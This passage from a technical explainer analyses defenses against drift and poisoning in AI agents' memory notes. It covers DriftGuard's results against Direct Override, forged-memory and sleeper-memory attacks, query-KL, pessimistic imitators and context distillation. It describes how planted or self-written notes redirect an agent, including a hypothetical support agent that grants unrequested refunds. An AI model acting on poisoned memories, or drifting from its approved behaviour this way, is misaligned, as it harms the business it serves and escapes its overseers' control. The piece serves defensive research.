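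Replaying every memory this way would be too slow in normal use, so the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the four outcomes. During a task, this risk model reads the request, the history so far and the retrieved memories. If it assigns a memory a high enough probability of any outcome, another model rewrites that memory before the agent acts.

Pan and colleagues tested the defense against three attacks. Direct Override adds explicit instructions to memories, MemoryGraft inserts forged records of past tasks, and Sleeper Memory plants memories that take effect only in certain situations. The results below come from Mem2ActBench, the benchmark on which undefended agents were most vulnerable.

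| Attack | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, DriftGuard | Task success, no defense | Task success, DriftGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Override | 46.7% | 5.3% | 47.7% | 77.3% |
| MemoryGraft | 48.3% | 4.2% | 38.3% | 75.1% |
| Sleeper Memory | 77.4% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 56.1% |

On the other two benchmarks, DriftGuard reduced attack success rates from 20–36% to 5–6%. It added about 1.5 seconds per task, mostly for rewriting memories, while direct replay took roughly 20 times as long.

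The risk model was much better than chance at finding the harmful memories but made many mistakes. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent and a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless memories, the risk model caught 55% to 73% of the harmful ones, depending on the benchmark. On the hardest benchmark, only about 4% of the retrieved memories were harmful, so roughly four out of five flagged memories would have been harmless.

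These false alarms matter because rewriting harmless memories can do damage. When the researchers lowered the threshold until the software rewrote nearly every memory, task success collapsed on all three benchmarks. This is the closest available test of whether a model can remove the instructions from notes and leave the facts, and the result is discouraging. But the model's prompt told it to look for harmful content, so it may have removed more than a neutral editor would.

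A memory's risk also depended on the situation. On one benchmark, the risk model ranked a random harmful memory above a random harmless one 94% of the time, but only 86% when the researchers removed the task's history from the model's input. So a note that passes a test when the agent saves it could still cause harm later in a situation the test cases didn't include.

Two features of DriftGuard would make it less suitable for self-written notes. First, its majority vote hides rare changes. If a note changes the refund decision in 4% of replays, a majority of three independent replays would show the change only about 0.5% of the time. Second, DriftGuard rewrites one memory at a time during training. If an agent has recorded the refund rule in two notes, removing either one may change nothing, so both would appear harmless. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture interactions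 between memories.

If developers test each new note only against the notes already in place, small effects can add up unnoticed, as they can over many rewrites of a prompt. Developers should also compare the full set of notes with the approved context from time to time.

In DriftGuard's experiments, the harmful memories came from known attacks, and the researchers chose each threshold using a held-out part of the same benchmark. They don't claim that the defense would work against unseen attacks. An agent's own bad lessons could be harder to recognize than planted attacks, since the agent may have written them after real successes.

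### Drift in the probability of the questions

Another proposal moves the penalty from the model's responses to its input. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (Zhou, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on mathematics with GRPO. The KL divergence on the model's responses stayed nearly flat and ended at 0.06, while a measure the paper calls query-KL kept rising and ended at 0.97.

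This looks like evidence that an agent's context can drift without any sign in its responses, but query-KL measures something else. The researchers trained on a fixed set of about 8,500 problems. They define the "query distribution" through the probability that the model itself gives to the text of a question:

P(q) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

where x₁ to x_T are the question's tokens. Training on answers changes the model's weights, which also changes how probable the model makes the wording of the questions. The model received the same questions throughout and had no influence over them.

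The reported numbers aren't exact KL divergences either, because the definition requires questions sampled from the trained model and the software used the fixed training questions. They still measure a change in the model, since the new weights assign different probabilities to familiar text.

Zhou and colleagues then replaced the usual KL penalty with a penalty on query-KL and gave more weight in training to questions that were probable under the original model. Average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks and a range of sampling temperatures rose from 27.4% with ordinary GRPO to 33.6%. Without any KL penalty, training failed to converge, so the query penalty seems to have helped keep it stable. In runs of 1,000 steps, their method deteriorated less than ordinary GRPO but could still collapse.

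For the support agent with frozen weights, query-KL would be zero whatever its notes contained. If training changed the weights, query-KL might rise, but the increase would reveal nothing about refunds in particular.

The idea becomes more relevant if developers apply it to text the agent writes. Replacing the question with a note sampled from the agent in the approved context gives

KL( π(m | m₀) ‖ π₀(m | m₀) ),

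which is the divergence from writing the note, already part of the whole-history divergence. This version would also lose one practical advantage of Zhou and colleagues' method, in which the software scores each training question with the reference once and stores the result. New notes have to be scored as the agent writes them.

### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues address a different weakness, that an imitator can give too much probability to things the people it imitates would never do. They propose using a pessimistic imitator as the reference, based on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It weights hypotheses about the people in the same way as an ordinary Bayesian imitator, but combines them differently:

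1. It ranks the hypotheses by weight.
2. It keeps each hypothesis whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The number α is small and positive.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives it.

In symbols, for a history h and an action a,

ν_α(a | h) = min ν(a | h), taken over the remaining hypotheses ν.

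If the hypotheses disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1. The imitator uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. For example, if one hypothesis assigns 60% to a refund and 40% to a refusal, and another assigns 1% and 99%, the imitator refunds 1% of the time, refuses 40% of the time and asks for help the other 59%.

The guarantee depends on keeping the true hypothesis μ, which describes how the people really behave. If α is less than δ times the weight that μ had at the start, then μ remains in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people would, so

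KL( π ‖ ν_α ) ≥ KL( π ‖ μ ).

If developers limit the agent's KL divergence from the imitator, the same limit therefore applies to the agent's divergence from the people being imitated, which an ordinary imitator doesn't guarantee. If the people would never take some action, the imitator gives it probability zero, so an agent with a finite KL budget can't take it.

In the earlier example of the silent teacher, constant silence added at most 6.9 nats to the penalty in total, because an ordinary imitator learned to predict it. If the teacher leaves 1% of turns blank and the pessimistic imitator keeps that hypothesis, it never assigns a blank turn a probability above 1%. Each blank turn adds at least 4.6 nats, so ten add at least 46.

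This result assumes that the imitator learns only from data that people produced. If it also treated the agent's blank turns as evidence about the teacher, each blank turn would reduce the weight of the true hypothesis. With α at 0.0005, four blank turns would be enough to remove that hypothesis from the set. Developers would have to keep the agent's own actions and notes out of the evidence about people's behavior.

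The pessimistic imitator doesn't solve the problem with the refund rule either. The guarantee limits the agent to what people would do in the same context, and that context includes the note. Human employees who read that their workplace rewards refunds might grant them too. If they would do so in 60% of cases, the agent could do the same without any divergence. Developers would have to give the imitator the approved context, or count the agent's divergence when it writes the note.

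Requests for help are another drawback. In an extreme case, the imitator gives every action probability zero, so the agent can do nothing without a person. Cohen and colleagues cite a result that requests become rarer because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite, but the total number of requests can still be unlimited. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t satisfies the result and leads to about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million.

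Nobody has tested the proposal on a language model, because the imitator would have to consider too many hypotheses to compute. Developers might approximate it by training several models and using the lowest probability that any of them gives each action. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. Models trained on similar text could easily miss the same possibilities. The researchers also accept that keeping an agent close to human behavior could limit how far it surpasses people.

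### Training a note's effect into the weights

Developers could also use context distillation, which trains a note's effect into the weights, to measure that effect. They would copy the agent, train the copy to act without the note as the agent acts with it, and compare the copy with the reference while both read the approved context. If the training worked perfectly, even without the note the copy would grant unrequested refunds in 60% of cases, and the ordinary KL penalty would be the full 2.09 nats.

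The result would equal the fixed-context divergence, which developers can estimate without training anything. Distillation makes more sense if they want to replace the note permanently and test the new model as they would any other. But they can then no longer undo the change by deleting the note, and the training may also change other behavior.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, explain why distillation can move a model further than necessary. Take a base model that succeeds at a task some of the time. Of all the policies with a given higher success rate, the one closest to the base model in KL makes every successful response more probable by the same factor and every failed response less probable by another factor. Call this policy Q, the distilled policy D and the base policy P. If D and Q succeed equally often, then

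KL( D ‖ P ) = KL( Q ‖ P ) + KL( D ‖ Q ).

The equation holds because the log-ratio of Q to P takes only two values, one for success and one for failure, so its average is the same under D as under Q. The last term is the excess divergence, which comes from everything the distilled policy has copied apart from its success rate, such as a style of reasoning or a format.

The equation works for any yes-or-no outcome, including a refund. Suppose the support agent's notes contain the refund rule and a template for announcing refunds. The agent always uses the template for refunds, while the template appears in only 1% of the reference's refund messages. The change in the refund rate accounts for 2.09 nats and the template for another 0.6 · ln(100), or about 2.76. A developer who saw only the total of 4.86 nats would overestimate how much the decision had changed.

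Wang and colleagues also compared GRPO with a self-distillation method called SDPO, in which a model learns to match a copy of itself that reads extra material such as a correct solution. They trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. After the first stage, SDPO had raised accuracy on AIME problems from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. After all four stages, SDPO's accuracy on AIME had fallen to 34.4%, and its accuracy on tool use was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% for the original model. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

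That version of SDPO used a frozen copy as the teacher. When the teacher instead moved 5% of the way toward the student's weights at each step, the model collapsed during the third stage, probably because of a feedback loop in which the teacher picked up the student's quirks and then reinforced them. An agent that repeatedly distills its own notes into its weights, then uses those weights to write new notes, could have a similar problem.

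The experiments support the idea of excess drift only indirectly. Wang and colleagues found larger changes in SDPO's weights and in the embeddings of its responses, but neither result measures the excess KL in their equation. Their models also read different material for each problem, while an agent's notes may stay the same across many tasks. When Ye and colleagues distilled a single set of Sokoban lessons, the model's score on an unrelated test barely fell.

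Forgetting may be partly reversible. Wang and colleagues moved the weights of their mathematics-trained model halfway back toward the original, keeping only the largest components of the change. AIME accuracy fell from 56.4% to 50.2%, while accuracy on logic puzzles recovered from 74.5% to 79.4%, close to the original model's 81.6%. For a distilled refund rule, moving the weights halfway back might lower the refund rate without returning it to 1%, so developers would still need to test the model's refund decisions.
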